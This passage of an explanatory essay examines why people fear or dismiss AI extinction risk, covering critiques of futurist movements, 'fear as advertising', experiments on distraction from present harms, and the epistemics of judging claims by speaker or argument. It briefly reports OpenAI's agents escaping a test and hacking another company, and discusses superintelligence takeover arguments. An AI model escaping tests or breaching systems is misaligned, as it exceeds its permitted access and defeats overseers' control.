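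Alexander is a little unfair to her. He summarises her as arguing that the last group must be right because of who is in it, whereas she said she was describing motives and backgrounds, "however unscientifically", to prepare for a political struggle over whose vision of the future wins. For that purpose it makes sense to ask who has the money, and the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman has defended her for not debating the futurists' arguments. But she goes beyond that purpose when she writes that the worst case is capitalism carrying on with better tools, rather than a vindictive AI, and that the average person would see no difference between a singularity and the present. Alexander answers that after a bad singularity the average person would be dead. The wealth and sex of futurists can't settle these disagreements about what machines might do.

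### A family of ideologies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements in question, looks at what these people believe instead of who they are. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and developed the idea with Timnit Gebru. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay by Torres, goes through them in order:

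- Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings, for example to give them indefinitely long lives or new senses.
- Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarians expect the singularity to bring about the transhumanist future.
- Cosmists look forward to uploading minds into computers and living in virtual worlds.
- Rationalists, in the sense of the community around LessWrong, try to improve their own reasoning.
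- Effective altruists apply similar methods to the question of how to do good.
- Longtermists think that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres use this bundle to explain why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to handle any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their evidence, which consists of writings by leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. The argument runs roughly as follows:

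1. AGI is a strange thing to build, because engineers can't properly test a machine for safety if it has no defined purpose.
2. Many organisations nevertheless treat it as an unquestioned goal.
3. Their founders and funders overlap heavily with the seven movements, which promise a post-human paradise and descend, through transhumanism, from twentieth-century eugenics.
4. Within that worldview, superintelligent AI is the quickest route to paradise, and a superintelligence that went wrong would destroy it.
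5. So the race to build AGI and the fear of it come from one ideology.

This would explain why the same people warn about AI and fund it, which puzzles many newcomers. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and also co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk. Musk, who had compared AI to summoning a demon, helped to start OpenAI. Altman, his co-founder, signed up with a company that preserves brains for later uploading and put $180 million into another that tries to lengthen life. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but the profit motive explains less convincingly why people backed AGI when nobody had anything to sell.

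In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts about half of this argument. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future, though the two men want opposite things. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions about things like elections and free speech, and still disagree about a great deal. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become post-human. Torres's definition hides this because it counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList. That would include a LessWrong regular who gives a tenth of her salary to effective altruism's malaria charities.

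Some people outside these movements also fear AI, which is evidence against the theory that the ideology produced the fear. In 1951, decades before the Extropian movement began, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Bernie Sanders, who is not a transhumanist, wants to ban superintelligent AI. Torres, who left longtermism, also supports a moratorium on AI research, although for different reasons. The theory better explains the people who build AI than those who worry about it, since many people from these movements were involved in the early history of OpenAI and DeepMind.

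Torres also makes the fear sound more exotic than it needs to be. In the essay, longtermists worry about AI mainly because it could prevent future people from being born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks there could be 10<sup>58</sup> of them, living as digital minds. But a 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think it might kill everyone within 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

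The link to eugenics shows even less about whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation, which critics of AI also use. Gebru and Torres's account of present attitudes is more relevant, including the preoccupation with IQ and a racist email that Bostrom once sent to the Extropian list. He has apologised for its language but, according to Torres, not for its claim about race and intelligence. These attitudes are a good reason not to let a few people from this circle decide what a machine "beneficial for all of humanity" should do, but they are no reason to think that the machine would be easy to control.

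### Fear as advertising

A more cynical explanation is that people profit from spreading fear. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Yann LeCun (2023) defines it as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology and so draws on and mirrors its promoters' hype. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he recommended Vinsel's essay, so an industry executive had found a use for a term meant for the industry's critics.

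Vinsel complained that academic critics who write in horror about an all-powerful algorithm have accepted the salesman's claims about what it can do. Vice made a much stronger accusation, that the companies want people to be afraid, when it titled a podcast episode with him *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna group the doomers with the boosters, because both present AI as enormously powerful and more or less inevitable. A 2025 episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, traces how science fiction has influenced the boosters.

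The mechanism is plausible. A product would have to be powerful to end the world, so investors can take a warning from its maker as a sign of that power. The warning may also help the company with regulators. In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres complain that companies present themselves as "AI safety" organisations guarding humanity's future while they release unsafe products and avoid responsibility for them. This would explain why executives sign statements about extinction and continue to develop AI.

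But "fear is advertising" can mean that people express fear in order to sell AI, or only that their fear happens to help sell it. Only the first would be bad faith. If that were what people were doing, those who profit most from AI should make the most alarming claims, and people with nothing to sell should be calmer.

The evidence fits neither prediction well. Jensen Huang and Andreessen both profit from AI, yet Huang opposes a slowdown and Andreessen thinks the chance of doom is very low. If fear were good advertising, they would presumably use it. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before there were chatbots to promote. A reader who commented on Newport's sceptical blog post *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* is an even clearer case, because his fears do not obviously advertise any company. He researches the safety of superintelligence, but he thinks that language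 models are not on the path to it and that it will not arrive within five years.

The timing is ambiguous as well. Fear and investment both rose after 2022, which fits the idea that fear attracted the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT first attracted the money and faster development then made more people worry.

Some of the industry's left-wing opponents also find the advertising theory unhelpful. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they consider dangerously inadequate for understanding what is going on. They are concerned with lost jobs and with visas revoked because of AI tools, and calling AI a con does little to explain either.

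### What the warnings cost

If companies warn about AI only to advertise, we would expect them to stop as soon as the warnings cost them money. Anthropic provided a test of this on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

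A company earns nothing from the public on a model it hasn't released, and competitors may get ahead during a six-week delay. If it only wanted to sound dangerous, it could have published another essay for much less money.

A sceptic can read the same announcement as serving Anthropic's interests. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic, meanwhile, got headlines about a model so powerful that its makers hesitated to train it. In 2019 OpenAI likewise withheld the full version of GPT-2 at first for fear of misuse, though GPT-2 gave Kelsey Piper an account of a president who never existed. Amodei has also called for a general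 slowdown, and a slowdown that binds everyone may suit a company already near the front.

How much the delay should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If, for illustration, a frightened company had a 30% chance of making such an announcement and a company that was only advertising had a 15% chance, the ratio would be 2. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then think sincerity twice as likely as advertising, which is a real but modest change. The pause in releases is better evidence, provided it lasts, because it means giving up income from models that could already be on sale. A delay of a year would be better still, as would support for a law that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors.

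Jacob Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he is sincere, but not that the executives he left behind are. The warnings have also hurt the industry politically by leading Sanders and Casar to plan a ban on its product, so if the warnings were meant as advertising, they have backfired badly.

So deliberate advertising seems a weak general explanation for why people fear AI. Much more plausibly, sincere warnings also make AI products sound impressive, and some executives don't mind this effect.

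### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics also complain that talk of extinction does damage, even when sincere, by drawing attention away from what AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the complaint into two premises, that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment or a bigger role for technology executives, and that those effects distract from present harms. For each effect, a critic has to show that it occurs, that the talk caused it, and that it distracts people from present harms. Critics may be able to show this in some cases. Executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well divert attention from current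 harms, and so could very abstract talk about future systems that plays down existing ones.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, having registered their plans in advance. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others saw headlines about its benefits. If people can only worry so much, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about biased software.

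They did not. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and left their concern about immediate harms as high as before.

Reading such headlines is unlikely to have a large distraction effect, but the experiments could have missed a very small one. If the three experiments were about the same size and each had three or four groups, each group contained roughly 900 to 1,200 people. A single experiment with groups of that size would usually detect a drop of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is an eighth of the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.

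Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from spending years surrounded by talk of doom. And respondents could say they were very concerned about every problem, whereas parliaments and funders have to choose, because an hour of a committee's time or a million dollars spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on software used in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experiments count against a simple theory of distracted individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the agenda of regulators. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

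Vinsel's later complaint is about institutions of this kind. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected in 2024 that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology in public but study whichever new invention is getting the most attention, often before many people use it. If he is right, hype can misdirect researchers even though headlines don't misdirect survey respondents. Testing this would require counting grants, papers and hearings over several years and estimating what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

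### An idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, grants that the people who fear superintelligence are unusually clever, but he counts their cleverness against them. He gave this explanation in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*.

He begins with the argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he reduces to six premises:

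1. Thinking minds exist.
2. Brains are ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what they do.
3. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Anyone who accepts all six premises should expect that a machine of human ability would soon leave humans far behind. Among his many objections, Cegłowski argues that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier. He also argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition, because the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft.

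He then says that people should hesitate even if they find the argument convincing. He imagines visitors in robes who come to the door and make an irrefutable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. You should join them on the inside view, which considers only their reasons, but shut the door on the outside view, which considers what sort of people they are and how such stories usually turn out. Cegłowski knows he is easily persuaded, because he once drove home through the forests of Vermont terrified of abduction after listening to late-night radio. He also borrows an idea from Alexander, who used to read crackpot histories and find each one convincing until he read the next. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worth very little.

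Cegłowski thinks the fear of superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside. It has an all-powerful being that may be good or evil, several routes to immortality, an urgent need to act and a constant need for money. He thinks clever people are especially vulnerable because they can follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and still feel sure of it. If he is right, more intelligent people should be more likely to fear AI, and others shouldn't be afraid just because many brilliant people are. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy would also be wrong to attribute doubts about AI risk to mistaken thinking, since mistaken thinking would explain the fear instead.

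He is right that long arguments are fragile. If each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. At 80% each, it is about 26%. Someone who finds every step convincing and concludes that doom is certain is making a serious mistake. But the argument's fragility is no reason to ignore it, because even a 26% chance of disaster would justify an enormous effort to prevent it.

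The comparison with a cult depends on which features one notices. Cegłowski opens his talk with the Los Alamos physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Like members of a cult, they lived in a remote compound and believed the fate of the world was in their hands. He calls their concern legitimate, and says they could be confident in the answer because they understood the physics fairly well. The outside view is a good reason to demand strong evidence from people with strange beliefs, but somebody still has to look at any evidence they produce. Clever people are also good at finding reasons to ignore an inconvenient danger, so the same suspicion applies to brilliant sceptics.

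Some of Cegłowski's objections are weaker now than when he made them. In 2016 he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it with the technology of the time, and he pictured an artificial mind stuck on a server that would have to talk people into helping it. Ten years later OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked another company. That doesn't mean AI will cause extinction, but people who follow his advice to distrust long arguments no longer have to rely on them, because researchers can put AI systems in situations where escape or deception is possible and record what they do.

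## Should a claim be judged by its speaker or by its argument?

People who trace a belief about AI to its holder's wealth, ideology or fear of losing work have usually not shown that the belief is false. Some writers conclude that nobody should discuss a speaker's motives until someone has answered the argument. But most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves, so they have little to go on except who is speaking.

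### Bulverism

In an essay from the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis argued that we must refute a man's claim before asking what led him astray (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). Lewis found people skipping the first step so often that he named the habit Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, five-year-old Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realised that he would never need to refute anybody again, since he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain the error.

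Bulver's father was right about triangles, and would have been right whatever his motives. Lewis's targets were Freudians and Marxists. In the examples that FEE, a free-market foundation, takes from the essay, a Freudian tells people who consider Elizabeth I a great queen that they have a mother complex, and a Marxist tells people who value economic freedom that they only think so because of their class. Both diagnoses could be correct and Elizabeth could still have been a great queen. The same kind of diagnosis can also be made of Freudians, who had mothers, and Marxists, who belong to a class. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the distinction Lewis relied on, that all beliefs have causes and some of those causes are reasons. The Bulverist assumes that he has reasons for his beliefs and his opponent doesn't.

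The more general mistake is to judge a claim by its origin, which is called the genetic fallacy. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of Irrelevant and Inadequate Support* gives the example of dismissing chemistry because it grew out of alchemy. Chemists have long had better grounds for their claims than the alchemists did. Similarly, some engineers may have first met the idea of a machine that escapes its makers in a science fiction novel, but the idea should now be judged by whether they have found better grounds for it.

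The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. If a man expects superhuman AI in 2031 only because a fortune-teller predicted it, his opinion gives other people no reason to expect it or to rule it out.

Lewis compared the problem to checking a bank balance. If a man says he has plenty of money, his friends may suspect wishful thinking, but they can find out only by doing the sum. If the sum turns out wrong, they can then ask what misled him. This advice works well when the friends can add and have the bank statements. On AI, most people have neither the training to judge whether a new method makes a model safer nor access to the models that companies keep to themselves.

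### When a personal attack is fair

Logic textbooks usually list the ad hominem, an argument directed at the speaker, as a fallacy. Among its types they count plain abuse, accusations of bias, and the reply that the critic does the same thing. The philosopher David Hitchcock disagrees in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006). He takes a fallacy to be a mistake in reasoning that is fairly common and tends to deceive, so a kind of argument that is sometimes sound can't be one.

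Hitchcock supports this with real cases. In 2005 a Canadian cloud physicist told an audience, on a slide, that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock wrote to him suggesting that such remarks are a warning to examine the criticism very carefully, and the physicist replied that this was exactly his point. In another case, an official of the Fur Council of Canada answered Brigitte Bardot's campaign against seal hunting by listing her convictions for inciting hatred. Hitchcock considers this relevant, since the press had reported no arguments from her, only an appeal that got attention because she was famous. For the same reason, it is fair to ask what a film star who signs a letter about superintelligence knows about it.

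Hitchcock also defends the reply "you do it too", which AI executives hear when they warn of extinction while building more powerful systems. The reply obliges them to explain their conduct, though it can't show that the danger is unreal. They usually say that somebody less careful would otherwise build the systems first, and listeners can then judge whether that is a good excuse.

But some of the critics who described the reports about OpenAI's escaped agents as marketing seem to have inferred that the reports were false from a fault in whoever made them, so Hitchcock is too generous in saying that real people don't reason this way. Douglas Walton, a specialist in argumentation cited in Scientific American, has a better rule: an ad hominem is valid when the speaker's character or actions are relevant to the conclusion. Your honesty is relevant if I have only your word for something, but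 not if you have given me a proof that I can check.

### What a speaker's word is worth

How much a biased speaker's word should count depends, as with Anthropic's delay, on the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to the claim that a new AI model can break into a bank's computers. The table uses invented probabilities to show how that estimate should change when different speakers make the claim.

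| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable tester | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Salesman who says it regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| Speaker who tends to assert falsehoods | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 3.6% |

You get the last column by turning the starting belief into odds and multiplying by the ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The tester's word raises them to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. The salesman's word leaves them at 1 to 9. The last speaker's word lowers them to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%.

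A speaker's bias is usually a reason to ignore their testimony, and seldom a reason to believe the opposite. Their word is evidence against a claim only if they assert it more often when it is false than when it is true. A salesman who ignores the truth asserts it equally often whether it is true or false. People often overlook this when they hear that an AI company profits from alarming claims and conclude that the claims are probably false.

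Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in *The Bottom Line*. Two people each own a box, and one of the boxes contains a diamond. They bid to hire a clever arguer, who will argue that the diamond is in the higher bidder's box. His conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. If a curious inquirer reached the same conclusion after examining the boxes, it would be evidence about where the diamond is.

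Most speakers with a stake in the claim fall somewhere in between. If a company would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5, and a listener who gave the claim a 10% chance should raise that to about 14%. A statement against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence than an ordinary person's word. If a company would admit to a serious flaw in its own product 30% of the time when the flaw exists and 3% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 10, and an admission should move the listener from 10% to about 53%.

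### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so listeners need ways of estimating them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five sources of evidence:

1. The arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Whether other experts agree with them.
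3. What third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Take a schoolteacher who hears Geoffrey Hinton say that AI might wipe out humanity and Yann LeCun say that such fears are misguided.

She can listen to their arguments, but much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone in her position can't tell whether it is true. She can still notice how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more about the question. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because she first infers who is the better expert, and from that who is probably right. He admits it is delicate, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are.

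Credentials don't help much in deciding whom to believe. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that Hinton and LeCun differ so wildly that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The three men also won the prize for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, and designing such programs is a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi goes much further. He says that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. This is quite plausible for people who estimate the chance of something that has never happened, though not for engineers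 who calculate whether a bridge will stand.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may not come from bias, since companies might mainly pay for studies of drugs that already look good. Even so, readers should be less impressed by a favourable report if they know a drug company paid for it.

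This helps less with AI, because nearly everyone has an interest. An executive owns shares, a safety researcher needs grants from people who fear extinction, and a professor who has called AI a fad for ten years would be embarrassed to be wrong. Hinton reduced one conflict of interest in 2023 when he left Google, mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Goldman worries more about biases that affect an entire field, such as when researchers exaggerate their evidence to win funding. A novice can hardly detect this, because the other experts she might ask have the same bias. Researchers studying extinction from AI and those studying biased software would both find it harder to get funding if their subject turned out not to matter.

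Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check on the day. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain year can be checked in the same way, and many of their dates have already passed. Predictions of extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one, and the absence of disaster in 2026 is very little evidence against a prediction of disaster by 2050.

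Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examines Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. One of his examples is Yudkowsky's early confidence in a fast take-off, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. In a later note on the essay, Garfinkel says his main claim is that this confidence was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s because the arguments then had significant gaps. That claim is about Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time, so it could be correct even if a fast take-off happens.

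### Counting experts who are not independent

If the teacher can't choose between two experts, she might ask a hundred and go with the majority. Goldman first considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once she has heard the guru, his thousand followers tell her nothing new, even if he is usually right.

He puts this in terms of probability. Let *H* be the claim, and suppose that a first expert, *X*, believes it. The agreement of a second expert, *Y*, is further evidence for *H* only if

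P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

In words, *Y* has to be more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the two probabilities are equal. They are also equal for someone who agrees with *X* only 40% of the time, if he does so at random.

In the earlier example, a reliable tester's word raised a 10% belief to 25%. A second tester who is just as reliable and works separately raises it to 50%, and two more raise it to 90%. If colleagues merely repeat the first tester, the belief stays at 25%, however many of them there are. A colleague who checks the first tester's work, and agrees 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, raises the belief from 25% to 33%.

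Long lists of signatures under warnings about AI are weaker evidence than they look if many of the signatories got their opinion from the same few books. The same is true of sceptics who got theirs from the paper on stochastic parrots. But not everyone who has read the same book is a follower. Goldman allows that someone adds evidence if they hear another person's reasons, look for objections that person never considered and find that those objections fail. To judge a list, one would need to know how many of its signatories had tried to prove the claim wrong.

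In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and says that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If sensible people tend to pick reliable gurus, a large following is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if no follower checks a particular claim. The following is evidence only if people chose him for his accuracy, rather than for his charm or because their friends had already joined.

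### Prejudice and position

Judging a claim by its speaker can be unfair. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice about a speaker's identity makes a hearer believes him less than he should. Her best-known example comes from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Harper Lee's novel about Alabama in the 1930s. A white woman falsely accuses Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. The evidence shows that he is telling the truth, but prejudice keeps the white jurors from believing him. This wrongs Robinson and leads the jurors to a false conclusion. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they give his word a likelihood ratio of 1 or less when it deserves much more.

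The objection is to prejudice, since some facts about a speaker help predict whether a claim is accurate. For example, a reader may trust a drug company's report less because the company paid for it, and funding does help predict whether such reports are accurate. A manager shows prejudice if he ignores a warehouse worker's complaint about scheduling software because he assumes that warehouse workers don't understand computers. That assumption doesn't help him judge the complaint, because the worker may be the only person in the building who knows what the software does overnight.

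Fricker's central cases of testimonial injustice involve prejudices that follow people through many parts of life, such as work, politics and the courts. Rich investors seldom face such prejudice, so when a reader of Cathy O'Neil's essay dismisses someone for being a rich white futurist, it is probably not one of these cases. But if the futurist's argument is sound, the reader still misses it.

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from ideas in Marx, adds that a low social position can improve what people know. A servant has to understand her employer's household as well as her own, while the employer can remain ignorant of hers. Most standpoint theorists think people have to work out together what their experience shows, and that membership of a group doesn't make anyone right. Goldman similarly notes that a field that excludes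 certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence.

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joy Buolamwini found that a facial analysis program failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. Their results, published in 2018, showed error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. White engineers could have run this test, but apparently hadn't thought to. Buolamwini's experience led her to test for the problem, and her measurements convinced people who had never had that experience.

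A person's position is a good reason to listen to them about things they have seen and others haven't. It is a much weaker reason when the subject is superintelligence, which nobody has lived with. A privileged position can also be informative. An engineer at a leading AI company may have used models that the public won't see for months, though she probably also owns shares in the company.

### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

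Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that if a listener can follow the whole argument, it hardly matters who made it. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, it is sensible to believe the geologist. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

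He explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is running, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time, and nothing else makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you can see the sprinkler running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

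Yudkowsky thinks that truth and expert opinion are linked in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts hear them and come to believe it. An expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist. Somebody who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

P(claim is true | argument, expert believes it) = P(claim is true | argument).

This is exactly true only if the listener has the whole argument and understands it. Yudkowsky concedes that an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that outside a few technical areas people rarely give their full case, and often present only a small fraction of the arguments that convinced them. Yudkowsky wrote that the advice fails for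 global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that people who try to check the evidence themselves are "even more doomed" than those who try to decide whom to trust. Another commenter added that popular cranks often explain things better than experts do, and that the cranks' audiences wrongly think they understand the technical arguments.

A similar limit appears in Zack Davis's *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025), which discusses whether it matters who writes a critical comment on a blog. A commenter had pointed out a mathematical mistake in one of Davis's earlier posts, and the correction would have been just as good coming from a language model or a random number generator. But the source is irrelevant only once the reader knows the correction is right. Until then, it is reasonable to give more weight to a mathematician than to a stranger.

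How far a claim about AI can be judged by its argument alone depends on the claim. If a company says its model has proved a theorem and publishes a proof that independent software can check, nobody needs to trust the company to know whether the theorem is true. If a researcher says the chance of extinction is 20%, she can give arguments for taking the danger seriously, but hardly any argument leads to 20% rather than 5% or 50%. Most of the number comes from her judgment, so it matters how good her judgment is.

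### Selected evidence

A speaker who says only true things can still mislead by choosing which ones to say. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives an example. A coin is biased to land heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What is the chance that the coin favours heads?

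The speaker's words are the same and true in all three cases below, but the chance that the coin favours heads depends on how he chose which flips to report. Each head is twice as likely with a coin that favours heads as with the other coin. If he picked those three flips before seeing the results, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the chance is 89%. If he would have reported any three heads he could find, you learn only that there were at least three, which is nearly certain with a coin that favours heads and happens 70% of the time with the other, so the chance is about 59%. If he named every head there was, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to about 6%.

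People who post a chatbot's silliest mistakes and companies that post its most impressive work are both choosing examples that suit them. To judge the chatbot's reliability from these examples, readers need to know how many answers each poster looked through. Selection matters less for claims about what a system can do at all. One correct proof of a hard theorem shows that the system can produce such a proof, even if it failed a thousand times before, provided that nobody secretly helped. Similarly, one well-documented escape from a test shows that escape is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens.

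A weak argument from a determined advocate can count against the advocate's side. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes this point with a statistical model in which people choose the evidence they present. If a company has every reason to show its product at its best but manages only a feeble demonstration, it probably had nothing better to show, so the product is probably worse than one had thought.

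Yudkowsky warns against ignoring every unwelcome argument on the ground that someone selected it. People who have followed a debate for years usually know the best evidence on their own side. If an opponent then shows them an inconvenient fact, they have no reason to imagine that the opponent is withholding favourable facts they haven't seen, so they have to take the inconvenient one into account.

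### Reasons for refusing to debate

Benjamin Ross Hoffman's defence of O'Neil goes further. He thinks it can be reasonable not to engage with arguments at all. Some people, he says, use words mainly to convey information, while others treat them mostly as moves in a struggle between coalitions. He places Scott Alexander among the first group, which is why Alexander is baffled when a critic ignores what futurists argue. But Hoffman thinks most people have learned that someone who brings them an abstract argument is more likely to be recruiting than informing. For them, taking arguments at face value is like opening every email attachment. They look instead for signs, preferably hard to fake, of which side the speaker is on.

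Hoffman's best evidence is OpenAI. He says that when it announced its mission, practically every credible argument about AI risk implied that the mission was exactly the wrong thing to do. Someone who had used those arguments to predict how people worried about AI would spend their money would have been badly misled. Asking who had power and what they wanted might have worked better. Hoffman also mentions AI safety researchers' worry that future systems could produce the most persuasive possible argument for any conclusion. If such systems exist, a person who always follows the better argument will believe whatever the systems' owners choose.

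All this is a good reason for a busy person to decline a debate. If I know that a skilled speaker could convince me of a claim whether or not it is true, then my being convinced is almost no evidence that it is true, and I should believe roughly what I did before. But the same applies if I dislike the claim. Instead of saying that she couldn't judge whether a singularity would happen, O'Neil wrote as if she knew that it would make little difference to the average person. Distrust of futurists can't support that conclusion. A commenter on Hoffman's essay made much the same objection.

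Hoffman himself calls the strategy "almost a fully general defense against discourse" and finds it very sad. People who use it on everybody can't learn that their own side is wrong, because anyone who tells them so looks like an enemy. It also leaves them open to deception by friends. Swindlers often join a church or a club before selling to its members, because the members trust their own. Hoffman advises people who want a hearing to become trustworthy and to prove it in ways that are hard to fake, which is more likely to work than complaining that nobody listens.

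### An argument judged by its content

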